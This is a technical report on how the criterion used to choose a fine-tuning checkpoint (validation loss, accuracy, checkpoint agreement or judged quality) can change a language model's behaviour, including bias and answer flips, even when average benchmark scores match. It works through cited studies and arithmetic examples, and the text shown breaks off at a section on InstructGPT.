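# Checkpoint selection in fine-tuning: how the selection criterion changes a language model's behaviour when average scores match

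## Checkpoints, selection criteria and average scores

Developers who fine-tune a language model, which means training an already capable model further on a smaller set of examples, usually save its weights at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. A run may produce ten or thirty checkpoints, and the developers normally keep one. Choosing which one to keep is called checkpoint selection, and the rule they use is the selection criterion. Different criteria can lead to different checkpoints. This report examines the claim that two such checkpoints can have nearly the same average benchmark score and still behave differently, and that the criterion therefore changes the model without anyone noticing.

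In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with about eight billion parameters, on maths problems for ten epochs (full passes through the training data). Selecting by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference solutions more probability, gave the checkpoint from epoch 2. Selecting by accuracy, the share of held-out problems the model got right, gave the one from epoch 9. These checkpoints had similar averages on the two benchmarks closest to the training data, 51.7% for epoch 2 and 53.0% for epoch 9. On maths benchmarks further from the training data, epoch 2 did better by a wider margin, with 70.6% against 67.9%.

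Another case in the same table fits the pattern less well. With PiSSA, a variant of the training method, perplexity selected epoch 2 and accuracy selected epoch 10. Both checkpoints scored 65.5% on the distant benchmarks, but they differed by nearly three points on the close ones, which would be visible on a leaderboard. The table gives no error bars for either comparison. The effect therefore seems possible, but one run is weak evidence of how common it is.

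### What a fine-tuning run produces

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data are prompts paired with good responses from a person or a stronger model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each good response more probable given its prompt. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the good response, and the loss is large where that probability is small. The model never writes its own answer during training, and a different but correct solution is not rewarded.

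One step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, in runs of three, five and seven epochs, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. A batch had 64 examples, and an epoch of the smallest dataset took 46 steps. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and another at the last step. Their runs lasted 249, 252 or 756 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run.

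A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a short one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, typically rises briefly and then shrinks as the run nears its planned end, so a halfway checkpoint follows larger updates than a final one does. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a three-epoch run ended at 49.7% success, whereas the epoch-3 checkpoint of a seven-epoch run on the same data scored 51.7%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this example is only suggestive, but the distinction matters whenever a study compares training lengths instead of checkpoints.

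Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model computes with W + (α/r)BA. The scaling constant α is fixed, and the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using rank 64 means training about 3% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on four commercial datasets. LoRA trained between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters and achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, although full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons.

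Developers divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, choose between checkpoints using a validation set kept out of training, and use the test set only to score the chosen checkpoint. They also decide how closely the sets resemble one another. Ruan and colleagues trained on MetaMathQA, a collection of problems derived from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They took their validation set from the part of MetaMathQA not used for training. They tested on GSM8K and MATH, which count as in-distribution because the training problems were derived from them, and used six other collections as out-of-distribution tests.

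If a dataset contains rewritten versions of the same question, one version can end up in training and another in validation, and the validation score then partly measures memorisation. Chang and colleagues kept all variants of a source question in the same set. They put 2,695 of 3,000 GSM8K-type records in training and 305 in validation, and when they reconstructed the split, they found no source question in both sets.

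Reusing the validation set as a test set inflates the selected checkpoint's score, because the highest score among thirty candidates is partly due to luck on those items. Chang and colleagues measured this inflation, which they call same-item optimism, by choosing the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the evaluation items. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points (pp) on that half and by 0.05 pp on the other.

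### The usual criteria

- Lowest validation loss: keep the checkpoint that gives the highest average log-probability to the reference answers in the validation set. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss and ranks checkpoints identically.
- Highest validation accuracy: let each checkpoint write its own answers and keep the one with the most correct. For agents, models that act over many turns, the equivalent is the share of tasks completed.
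- Best judged answers: have people or another model grade the responses.
- Checkpoint agreement: keep the checkpoint whose answers most often match the commonest answer across all checkpoints of the run. This needs prompts but no correct answers.
- Final checkpoint: keep the last one, with no validation at all.

According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier work mostly either trained for one to four epochs and kept the last checkpoint, or selected by validation perplexity or accuracy. This is partly because of the work needed to evaluate each checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) records validation loss every 200 steps, but reports task accuracy, which required running the agent through four benchmarks, for only four checkpoints per run.

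Researchers can also use a criterion to decide when to end a run (early stopping), and the best criterion for that need not be the best for choosing a checkpoint afterwards. *Don't stop me now* (2026) tested both uses on classifiers. The metric that ultimately matters was the best criterion for choosing after the run in most configurations, while a validation loss of the same form as the training loss generally worked better for early stopping. This ranking may not hold for language models, but "selection by validation loss" can mean either procedure in a study, so it is worth checking which.

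### Four conditions for an unnoticed change

For a criterion to change behaviour without anyone noticing, four things must hold together:

1. The aggregate scores of the rival checkpoints match, or nearly.
2. The criteria lead to different steps.
3. The model behaves differently at those steps.
4. The difference in behaviour exceeds sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited number of items.

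Checkpoints far apart in training are more likely to differ in score, which makes it harder to find widely separated checkpoints with matching scores. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, validation loss was lowest at epoch 1 in 10 of 11 baseline runs, while the best task success always came at epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered these baselines' success rates by 2.1 to 6.7 points, so comparing success rates would have been enough to show that the two criteria disagreed.

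Chang and colleagues found smaller differences. The best and worst checkpoints of a run were typically 3.5 pp apart, but over 75 runs the checkpoint with the lowest loss scored only 0.76 pp below the final one on average. A reader comparing models would probably ignore a gap that small, and so could miss a change in behaviour. Selection criteria also sometimes agree. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, validation loss was lowest near step 600 for all three versions of the training data compared this way. Selecting by task accuracy would also pick step 600 for one version, but the final step, 1,396, for the other two.

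Comparing how checkpoints behave requires behavioural measures, which test things an accuracy score does not show, such as a model's biases, what it refuses and how it copes with a reworded prompt. Ruan and colleagues ran several such tests on checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10, which scored 75.6% and 76.4% on GSM8K. When they added a harmless opening phrase to each problem, the averages became 74.1% and 72.4%, so the later checkpoint went from slightly ahead to slightly behind.

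Sampling error starts to matter for differences of this size. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, each score is based on 3,000 development questions and has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less. Scores also vary with the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed produced roughly twice as much variation as its benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points either way.

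A difference between checkpoints can be larger than sampling error would explain and still be specific to one training run. Testing against sampling error is enough to support a claim that a criterion changed one particular model. Advice that a criterion tends to produce more robust or less biased models also requires the pattern to recur across seeds.

### Kinds of evidence, from closest to most distant

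Almost no experiments test all four conditions at once, so much of the evidence is indirect. It helps to sort that evidence by how closely it resembles the decision a developer faces.

*Rival-criteria evidence* is the closest to this report's question. It comes from comparing checkpoints that competing criteria chose from the same run, and includes the opening example, the comparisons by Chang and colleagues, and those in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*. Their weakness is that none compares the selected checkpoints on bias or refusals. All three compare them on accuracy or task success, and one includes unfamiliar problems.

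*Same-run evidence* comes from comparing different steps of one run without using a selection criterion to choose them. The prompt test on epochs 3 and 10 is an example, since the researchers picked those epochs to represent two stages of training. Such a comparison can show that behaviour changes during fine-tuning, but not whether any criterion in use would have selected those two steps.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints per run and counted the questions that some checkpoint answered correctly and the final one got wrong. These made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of a benchmark, depending on the model and the test. The highest figure may be inflated by guessing. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, on which the final checkpoint scored 25.3%, about what guessing yields. Eight independent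 rounds of guessing would get about 90% of the questions right at least once. The lowest figure is more reliable because it comes from MATH-500, where the answers are not multiple-choice and the final checkpoint scored 79.8%.

The epoch study by O'Neill and colleagues is slightly weaker evidence than comparisons of checkpoints from the same run. One of their models scored 0.73 on a test of instruction-following after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. But they trained a separate run for each epoch count, with its own learning-rate schedule, so the two-epoch model is not a checkpoint from the eight-epoch run.

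*Seed evidence* compares runs that share a recipe and differ only in their random choices. It helps to show whether runs with equal scores can behave differently, and how much variation to expect without any deliberate change. It doesn't show which step a criterion selects. Even accuracy can vary widely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, across five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. There is less evidence on behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measures cognitive biases across three seeds, describes the effect of fine-tuning randomness on such measures as largely unexplored.

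An older example is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which compares five copies of the language model BERT on a test of stereotypes. The copies were closer together on the overall scores than on the scores for particular demographic categories. (The paper calls them checkpoints, but they come from separate pretraining runs.)

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) compared fairness scores across 200 training runs with scores across epochs 100 to 300 of a single run, and found that the two distributions were empirically the same. If the same held for language models, a study comparing runs with different seeds would also indicate how far behaviour drifts between checkpoints of one run. That is doubtful, because a fine-tuning run of ten epochs or fewer may never reach the steady fluctuation that a network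 shows after a hundred.

*Pretraining evidence*, from the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, is the least direct. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that gender biases about professions in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, kept changing after the loss had levelled off. This fits the claim that checkpoints with similar average scores can behave differently. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025) shows how the choice of metric can affect which checkpoint is selected. On items whose correct answer was "female", one small model's accuracy stayed near zero throughout training, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer any checkpoint. The average rank of the correct answer among the model's predictions favoured a checkpoint around step 100,000.

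Neither study involves fine-tuning, and their amounts of data and distances between checkpoints are on a different scale. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) is somewhat closer, because it follows the open model family OLMo 2 from pretraining through post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. The earlier stages present another difficulty, because OLMo 2's developers merged several mid-training runs to make the 7B and 13B models. The bias study had to take one of those runs as representative, and none of that run's checkpoints is the model that went on to post-training.

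## How an average can hide a change in behaviour

Two checkpoints with the same aggregate score can differ a great deal. The next three examples use invented checkpoints and simple arithmetic to show why.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a developer averages 20 benchmarks with equal weight. If one checkpoint scores 10 points lower than another on a single benchmark and the same on the rest, its average is only 10/20 = 0.5 points lower. A gain of about 0.53 points on each of the other 19 would cancel the drop. In general, a change of d points on one of n benchmarks moves the average by d/n, so adding benchmarks to a suite makes a change on any one of them harder to see in the average.

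Something similar can happen inside one test. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, fine-tuned an open seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to teach computer science in Chinese, and tested it on 1,359 multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. The version they deployed scored 10.5 points below the original model on computer networks, but only 2.9 points below it overall. Networks supplied 171 of the questions, so the fall there took just 1.3 points off the total. (Networks was the worst-hit subject, and picking out the worst of eight probably exaggerates the fall a little.)

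In the second example, two checkpoints each answer 750 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. If they miss the same 250 questions, their results match on every question. If they miss entirely different ones, their results differ on 500 questions, though both still score 75%. If their misses were unrelated, the expected number of differences would be 375. Between one checkpoint and the other, accuracy changes by (G − L)/N, while the share of questions with a different result is (G + L)/N, where G is the number of questions that change from wrong to right, L is the number that change from right to wrong, and N is the total. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when the results on many questions change.

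The third example concerns the kind of mistake a model makes. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and nationality. One item describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue and the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds the missing information. Each item also has an opposite question (who was *not* forgetful?), so that a model that prefers one of the two labels in both questions does not count as stereotyping.

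On ambiguous questions the bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1).

Every answer other than "unknown" is an error here, so the fraction is the share of errors that follow the stereotype. Two checkpoints that are both 80% accurate on 1,000 ambiguous questions could look like this:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("unknown") | 800 | 800 |
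| Errors that follow the stereotype | 100 | 180 |
| Errors that go against it | 100 | 20 |
| Bias score | 0.2 × (2 × 0.5 − 1) = 0 | 0.2 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.16 |

At 80% accuracy the score cannot exceed 0.20, so checkpoint B's score of 0.16 is close to the worst possible. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) multiplies the score by 100, so it would report the two checkpoints' scores as 0 and 16.

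Parrish and colleagues found an example of this within one model, UnifiedQA. It was equally accurate on ambiguous questions about religion and nationality, but most of its errors about religion followed the stereotype, while its errors about nationality were more evenly split.

The bias score is also an average, so it can hide differences in the same way. In the race and ethnicity category, UnifiedQA showed very little bias on questions about anger and more on questions about criminality. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compare models answer by answer, measuring the share of a base model's biased answers that its fine-tuned version replaces with "unknown". This measure leaves out changes from "unknown" to a biased answer, which it would make sense to count as well when comparing two checkpoints.

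### Counting flips

Researchers have already used the answer-by-answer comparison in the second example to study model compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, "flips". Across seven tasks, most of the compression methods they tested changed accuracy by no more than 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

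When a model is disturbed, the gains and losses roughly cancel, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between a model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. At least a third of the changed wrong answers would typically land on the correct option, which is enough to roughly balance the losses.

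The same cancellation affects perplexity and validation loss. If some tokens become more probable and others less probable, the average loss can stay the same, so two checkpoints with equal loss can assign quite different probabilities to individual answers.

The analogy with compression is limited because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model. A flip between two checkpoints may be an improvement, a loss or nothing of interest, whereas every flip in a compressed model is a departure from the goal of copying the original.

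Some flips are just guesses that came out differently. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the share of questions that guessing alone turns from correct to incorrect is

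(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂).

The first factor is the share of questions the earlier model got right by luck, and the second is the chance that the later model gets such a question wrong. For two checkpoints at 75% on a four-option test, their product is 2.1% in each direction, or about 42 flips in 1,000 questions. At 25% accuracy, the total is 375 flips. After subtracting this baseline, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Some of the remaining forgetting was a change of format, with certain models trained on code answering with a number where the test expected a letter.

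Zhang and Fan's best fine-tuned model scored 70.79% and the original 70.86%, but 99 of the 1,359 answers changed correctness, 50 for the worse and 49 for the better. By the formula, guessing alone would produce about 77 flips. That is probably an overestimate, because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and will tend to make the same guesses. Even so, the 99 flips are weaker evidence that the model changed than they first appear.

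Guessing matters less on MATH-500, which has 500 problems and no answer options. Li and colleagues used it to compare released models with the models their developers had started from. One model scored 65.0% before fine-tuning and 64.8% after. The fine-tuned model failed 51 problems that the original had solved (10.2% of the test) and solved 50 that the original had failed. Some of these may be borderline problems that a model solves on one attempt and fails on the next.

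Even an unchanged model can flip answers if the software or batch size changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, reports that Blagojevich and Sunderland first measure these flips as a baseline, then attribute only the excess to compression. Checkpoint comparisons need the same baseline.

### Temporal forgetting, and how much of it is luck

Li and colleagues measured "temporal forgetting" as the share of questions that a model solved at some checkpoint but missed at the last one. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on solutions to maths problems, and separately trained the same models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. In the supervised runs, the forgotten share was 15.0% to 19.0% on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), 14.2% to 29.8% on MATH-500 and 49.0% to 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's abstract describes these figures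 as shares of the final errors, but they are shares of all the questions.

How much of this could luck produce? Suppose nothing changes during training, and every checkpoint has the same chance p of solving a given problem, independently of the others. The problem counts as forgotten if the final checkpoint fails and at least one of the seven before it succeeds. With q = 1 − p, the probability of that is

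q × (1 − q⁷) = q − q⁸.

A problem that each checkpoint solves 10% of the time has a 47% chance of counting as forgotten. If each checkpoint solves it 50% of the time, the chance is 50%. The chance is highest, at 65%, when each checkpoint solves the problem about 26% of the time. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond succeeds at almost exactly that rate, so guessing alone could produce more forgetting than the 56.1% observed there.

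Luck could also account for the MATH-500 figures, though more of the problems would have to be borderline. The seven-billion-parameter general model ended its supervised run at 69.8%, with 16.8% forgotten. Suppose it always solved 53% of the problems, never solved 13%, and had an even chance of solving each of the other 34%. We would then expect it to finish at about 70% with 17% forgotten, even if its abilities had not changed. We can't tell from one answer per checkpoint whether a third of the problems were really that uncertain.

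Li and colleagues removed sampling randomness by having the models always choose the most probable next token. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change in the weights can still change which one is chosen, and the rest of the solution then changes too. On the other hand, neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their successes are probably not independent, and the formula overstates the effect of luck.

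In a second experiment, which serves as a partial control, Li and colleagues took one reinforcement-learning run and compared 64 random answers per problem from the final checkpoint with 64 spread over all eight checkpoints. If each problem's chance of success were the same at every checkpoint, spreading the attempts would bring no advantage on average. Spreading them raised the share of maths competition problems solved at least once by 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025, which suggests that the checkpoints differed. However, an AIME set has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems and 4 points is about one. The gains may also have arisen because the final checkpoint produced less varied answers than the earlier ones, which would be a change in behaviour but not the loss of particular solutions.

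It is better to sample each problem many times at every checkpoint and compare the success rates. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. For each problem, they take the gap between the best success rate so far and the current one, and call the average of these gaps the unrecovered loss. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting rate to the best rate so far. The change in average accuracy equals the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss, so a model can improve overall while getting worse at many problems.

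The researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions from a reinforcement-learning run, once in the original order and once shuffled. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths, the two versions had nearly the same average accuracy, 21.5% and 22.2%. The ordered version had gained more on some problems (16.5 points against 14.3) and lost more on others (7.3 against 4.4). Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 46.8% of them at least once, while the shuffled version solved 52.1%. As a simplified example, suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50%, but with 64 attempts the first model will almost certainly solve both problems.

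The unrecovered loss is somewhat inflated because the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, as with same-item optimism. This matters less when comparing the two versions, since it affects both. But the results come from the ends of separate runs, so they show that nearly equal averages can go with different success rates, but don't show that this happens between two checkpoints a developer would choose from.

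### Underspecification and model multiplicity

A deeper reason to expect such differences is that training data and a score do not determine a single model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The existence of these models is called model multiplicity, and the set of them is sometimes called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

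The equation x + y = 10 holds for x = 5, y = 5 and for x = 9, y = 1, but x − y is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. Similarly, two checkpoints can match on a benchmark score, which is like the sum, and differ on a behavioural measure, which is like the difference. For example, if most of the nurses in a training set are women, a model can often work out whom a pronoun refers to from either the grammar or the stereotype, and both methods will score well.

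The study tested this on 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, 20 from each of its five pretraining runs, differing only in seed. On a pronoun task, all 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers also measured how closely each copy's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the copy's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08).

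Two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run may differ less in behaviour than these copies do, because they share a pretrained model and all the training steps up to the earlier checkpoint. But if they tie on accuracy, the developer still has to choose between them by another criterion, such as lower loss or a later step, and that criterion also determines which behaviour the developer gets.

### When an average is enough

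Averaging is well justified if all the benchmarks measure the same ability. Each score is then a noisy measurement of one quantity, and averaging removes much of the noise. With 20 benchmarks and an independent error of 2 points on each, the error of the mean is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. A small fall on one benchmark would probably be noise, and a developer would be right to let the other 19 outweigh it. Flips would not matter much either, because a checkpoint that fails 50 algebra problems another checkpoint solves, but solves 50 equally difficult ones the other fails, is for most purposes just as good at algebra.

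Dutta and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that accuracy alone may be enough if the model's intended use closely matches the benchmark. Harmon and colleagues object that factual questions are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The argument applies even less well to bias and refusals. A model can refuse too often or too rarely, so its refusal rate is not a measure of ability, and it is unclear what averaging it with a maths score would measure.

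*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* offers some evidence on whether a common ability underlies performance on different tests. The researchers fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then ran 12 stress tests, with changes such as added spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases. For nine of the 12, the models' scores had a rank correlation below 0.2 with their ordinary accuracy. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with one another, except where two tests measured the same weakness.

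This does not rule out a common ability. All 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test set, so there was little difference in ability for the stress tests to detect. The correlations would probably be much higher among models of very different strength, and an average is a reasonable way to rank such models. Checkpoint selection is usually closer to the case of the 100 copies, because the candidates already have similar scores.

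## Why validation loss, accuracy and judges pick different checkpoints

Selection criteria often disagree because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to an answer that someone else wrote, while accuracy and judged quality depend on what the model writes itself.

### How each criterion scores a checkpoint

To compute validation loss, the developer feeds the checkpoint a prompt followed by the reference answer, and records the probability it gives to each token of that answer. Chang and colleagues define the loss as

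loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | prompt, reference answer so far),

where the sum covers every token of every reference answer and T is the number of those tokens. The full name is token-mean negative log-likelihood. Long answers have more tokens, so they count for more.

Perplexity ranks checkpoints in the same order as loss if the developer takes the exponential of this overall average. Ruan and colleagues define perplexity for each answer separately, and averaging those values can change the order. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss of 1.0 on each of two equally long answers, and another has losses of 0.1 and 1.7. The second has the lower mean loss (0.9 against 1.0) but the higher mean perplexity (3.3 against 2.7), because the exponential increases the larger loss disproportionately.

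For accuracy, the checkpoint generates its own answer to each validation question:

accuracy = questions answered correctly / questions asked.

Chang and colleagues have the model choose the most probable token at every step, put its final answer into a standard form and require an exact match, so a faulty solution passes if it ends in the right number. With 305 questions, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.33 percentage points, so ties between checkpoints are likely.

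Checkpoint agreement replaces the correct answer with the commonest answer among all the checkpoints of the run:

agreement = prompts on which the checkpoint gives the commonest answer / prompts asked.

If five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 15, the criterion credits the three that answered 12, even if the right answer is 15. It therefore rewards any mistake that most of the checkpoints share.

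A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to give each response a single number, r. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They then trained the reward model to minimise the average, over pairs of responses, of

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

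If one response scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. The checkpoint's score is the mean of the response scores, r, over the validation prompts.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. Developers often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the checkpoint's response to a fixed comparison response.

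| Criterion | What the developer needs | Work for each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Prompts and full reference answers | One pass over each reference answer |
| Accuracy | Prompts and correct final answers | Generating every answer |
| Checkpoint agreement | Prompts | Generating every answer, for all checkpoints of the run |
| Reward-model score | Prompts and a trained reward model | Generating and scoring every answer |
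| Judge's win rate | Prompts and comparison responses | Generating every answer and paying for a judgement on it |
| Final checkpoint | Nothing | None |

One of Chang and colleagues' longer runs had 31 checkpoints and 305 validation questions, so selecting by accuracy means generating 9,455 answers. Selecting by loss also takes 9,455 passes through the model, but each pass processes a whole reference answer at once, whereas the model generates its own answers one token at a time. Selecting with a judge requires 9,455 judgements in addition to generating the answers.

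Some researchers try to select checkpoints without a validation set. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a checkpoint by its rewards on the training examples where the model was least certain of its output. This method matched or beat selection on validation data. Reinforcement learning already produces the records it needs, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't, because it involves no rewards.

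### How loss can rise while accuracy holds

Many questions have several valid solutions, but the validation set usually contains only one of them. Suppose a question asks for 25% of 80 and the reference solution begins by dividing 80 by 4. Multiplying 80 by 0.25 works just as well. Treating the first step as a single token, two invented checkpoints might give it these probabilities:

| First step | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
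|---|---|---|
| Divide by 4 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Multiply by 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Something wrong | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Loss on this step | 0.69 | 3.0 |

If each checkpoint takes its most probable step and finishes the sum correctly, both answer 20, so accuracy is unchanged. But the loss on this step has more than quadrupled. The later checkpoint is also slightly less likely to start with a wrong step (2% versus 5%).

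Averaging over tokens shrinks the increase, but not always to a negligible size. In a 30-token reference answer whose other tokens keep their probabilities, this one step raises the mean loss by 2.3/30, or about 0.077. If one in seven validation answers of that length contained such a step, the overall loss would rise by 0.011. That is slightly more than the 0.01 margin from the best loss within which O'Neill and colleagues treat learning rates as near-optimal.

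Ruan and colleagues suggest that this likely explains what they call over-memorization, a stage of fine-tuning in which perplexity on test answers rises while test accuracy stays steady. In a 20-epoch run with a small learning rate, perplexity on GSM8K reached 16, meaning the model gave a typical reference token a probability of about 1/16, but accuracy was still above 70%. Larger learning rates made this stage start sooner.

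Two developers who both select by perplexity could still keep different checkpoints from the same run if they use different validation data. Perplexity rose more on GSM8K than on held-out problems from the training collection, which resemble the training data more closely.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the pattern outside maths, with mixed results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity rose from 1.66 before fine-tuning to 4.08 by epoch 10, while the share of problems solved rose from 37.8% to 50.6%. Perplexity was lowest before fine-tuning, so selecting by it would have kept the original model. However, the training examples came from another collection, so some of the rise in perplexity may reflect a change in coding style.

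The evidence from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is much weaker. Perplexity rose from 4.5 at epoch 2 to 40.5 at epoch 10, while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. Neither score is better than guessing, so the stable accuracy does not show that the model kept any ability.

### Confident mistakes

Loss and accuracy can diverge even when there is only one valid answer, because the logarithm in the loss allows an unlimited penalty for a confident mistake, while accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose that between two checkpoints the probability of 99 reference tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the probability of one other falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. The mean loss rises from 0.127 to 0.143, although the model has improved on 99 of the 100 tokens. *Don't stop me now* describes earlier work in which Venter, Theunissen and Davel found this pattern in real networks, where a few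 examples with extremely large losses raised the average while accuracy held or improved.

The experiments in *Don't stop me now* help to separate this explanation from the one about multiple solutions. They use classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so a model cannot be right by another route. The study trained small networks on 26 tables of data and a larger network on two image collections. It scored each criterion by the relative gap

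(best test score in the run − test score of the selected checkpoint) / best test score in the run.

The study reports the 95th percentile of these gaps, which is close to the worst case and is a poor guide to the typical gap. It covers 18 combinations of data type, training loss and target metric (accuracy or one of two alternatives). When the researchers chose a checkpoint after the run had finished, selecting by cross-entropy (the classifier's version of validation loss) gave a larger gap than selecting by the target metric in all 18 combinations. For image models trained with cross-entropy, the accuracy gap was 18.3% when they selected by cross-entropy and 1.8% when they selected by accuracy.

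The same study tested C-Loss, which limits the penalty for any one mistake. On those image models, its gap was 1.6%, about as good as accuracy's, and it beat cross-entropy in 16 of the 18 combinations. This suggests that cross-entropy's unlimited penalty causes much of its worse performance, although C-Loss also differs from it in other ways.

The results changed when the criterion also decided when to stop training, which the study simulated by ending each run after 20 epochs without improvement. For the tabular models trained with cross-entropy and scored by macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes, stopping early raised the near-worst gap from 17.1% to 43.4% when macro-F1 was the criterion and from 31.2% to 33.5% when cross-entropy was. One plausible reason is that macro-F1 can stay flat for many epochs and a tie did not count as an improvement, so the rule could end a run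 before it reached better checkpoints. The study included no transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

### The model's own mistakes

Validation loss and accuracy also differ in the text the model continues from. When the developer computes the loss, the model predicts each token from the preceding part of a correct reference answer, even if it would have made a mistake much earlier on its own. In use, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes.

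The difference is probably greatest for agents. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* points out that a model trained only on a teacher's complete attempts never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. A validation set made of such attempts would not test recovery either. Small improvements per turn can also compound over a long task. If a ten-turn task fails at the first bad turn, raising the chance of a good turn from 95% to 97% raises the success rate from 60% to 74%. That improvement might hardly change the average loss, and a few confident mistakes elsewhere could outweigh it.

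### InstructGPT, LIMA and selection by judged quality

Many uses of a language model have no single correct answer, so accuracy can't be used as a criterion. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when they built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent.

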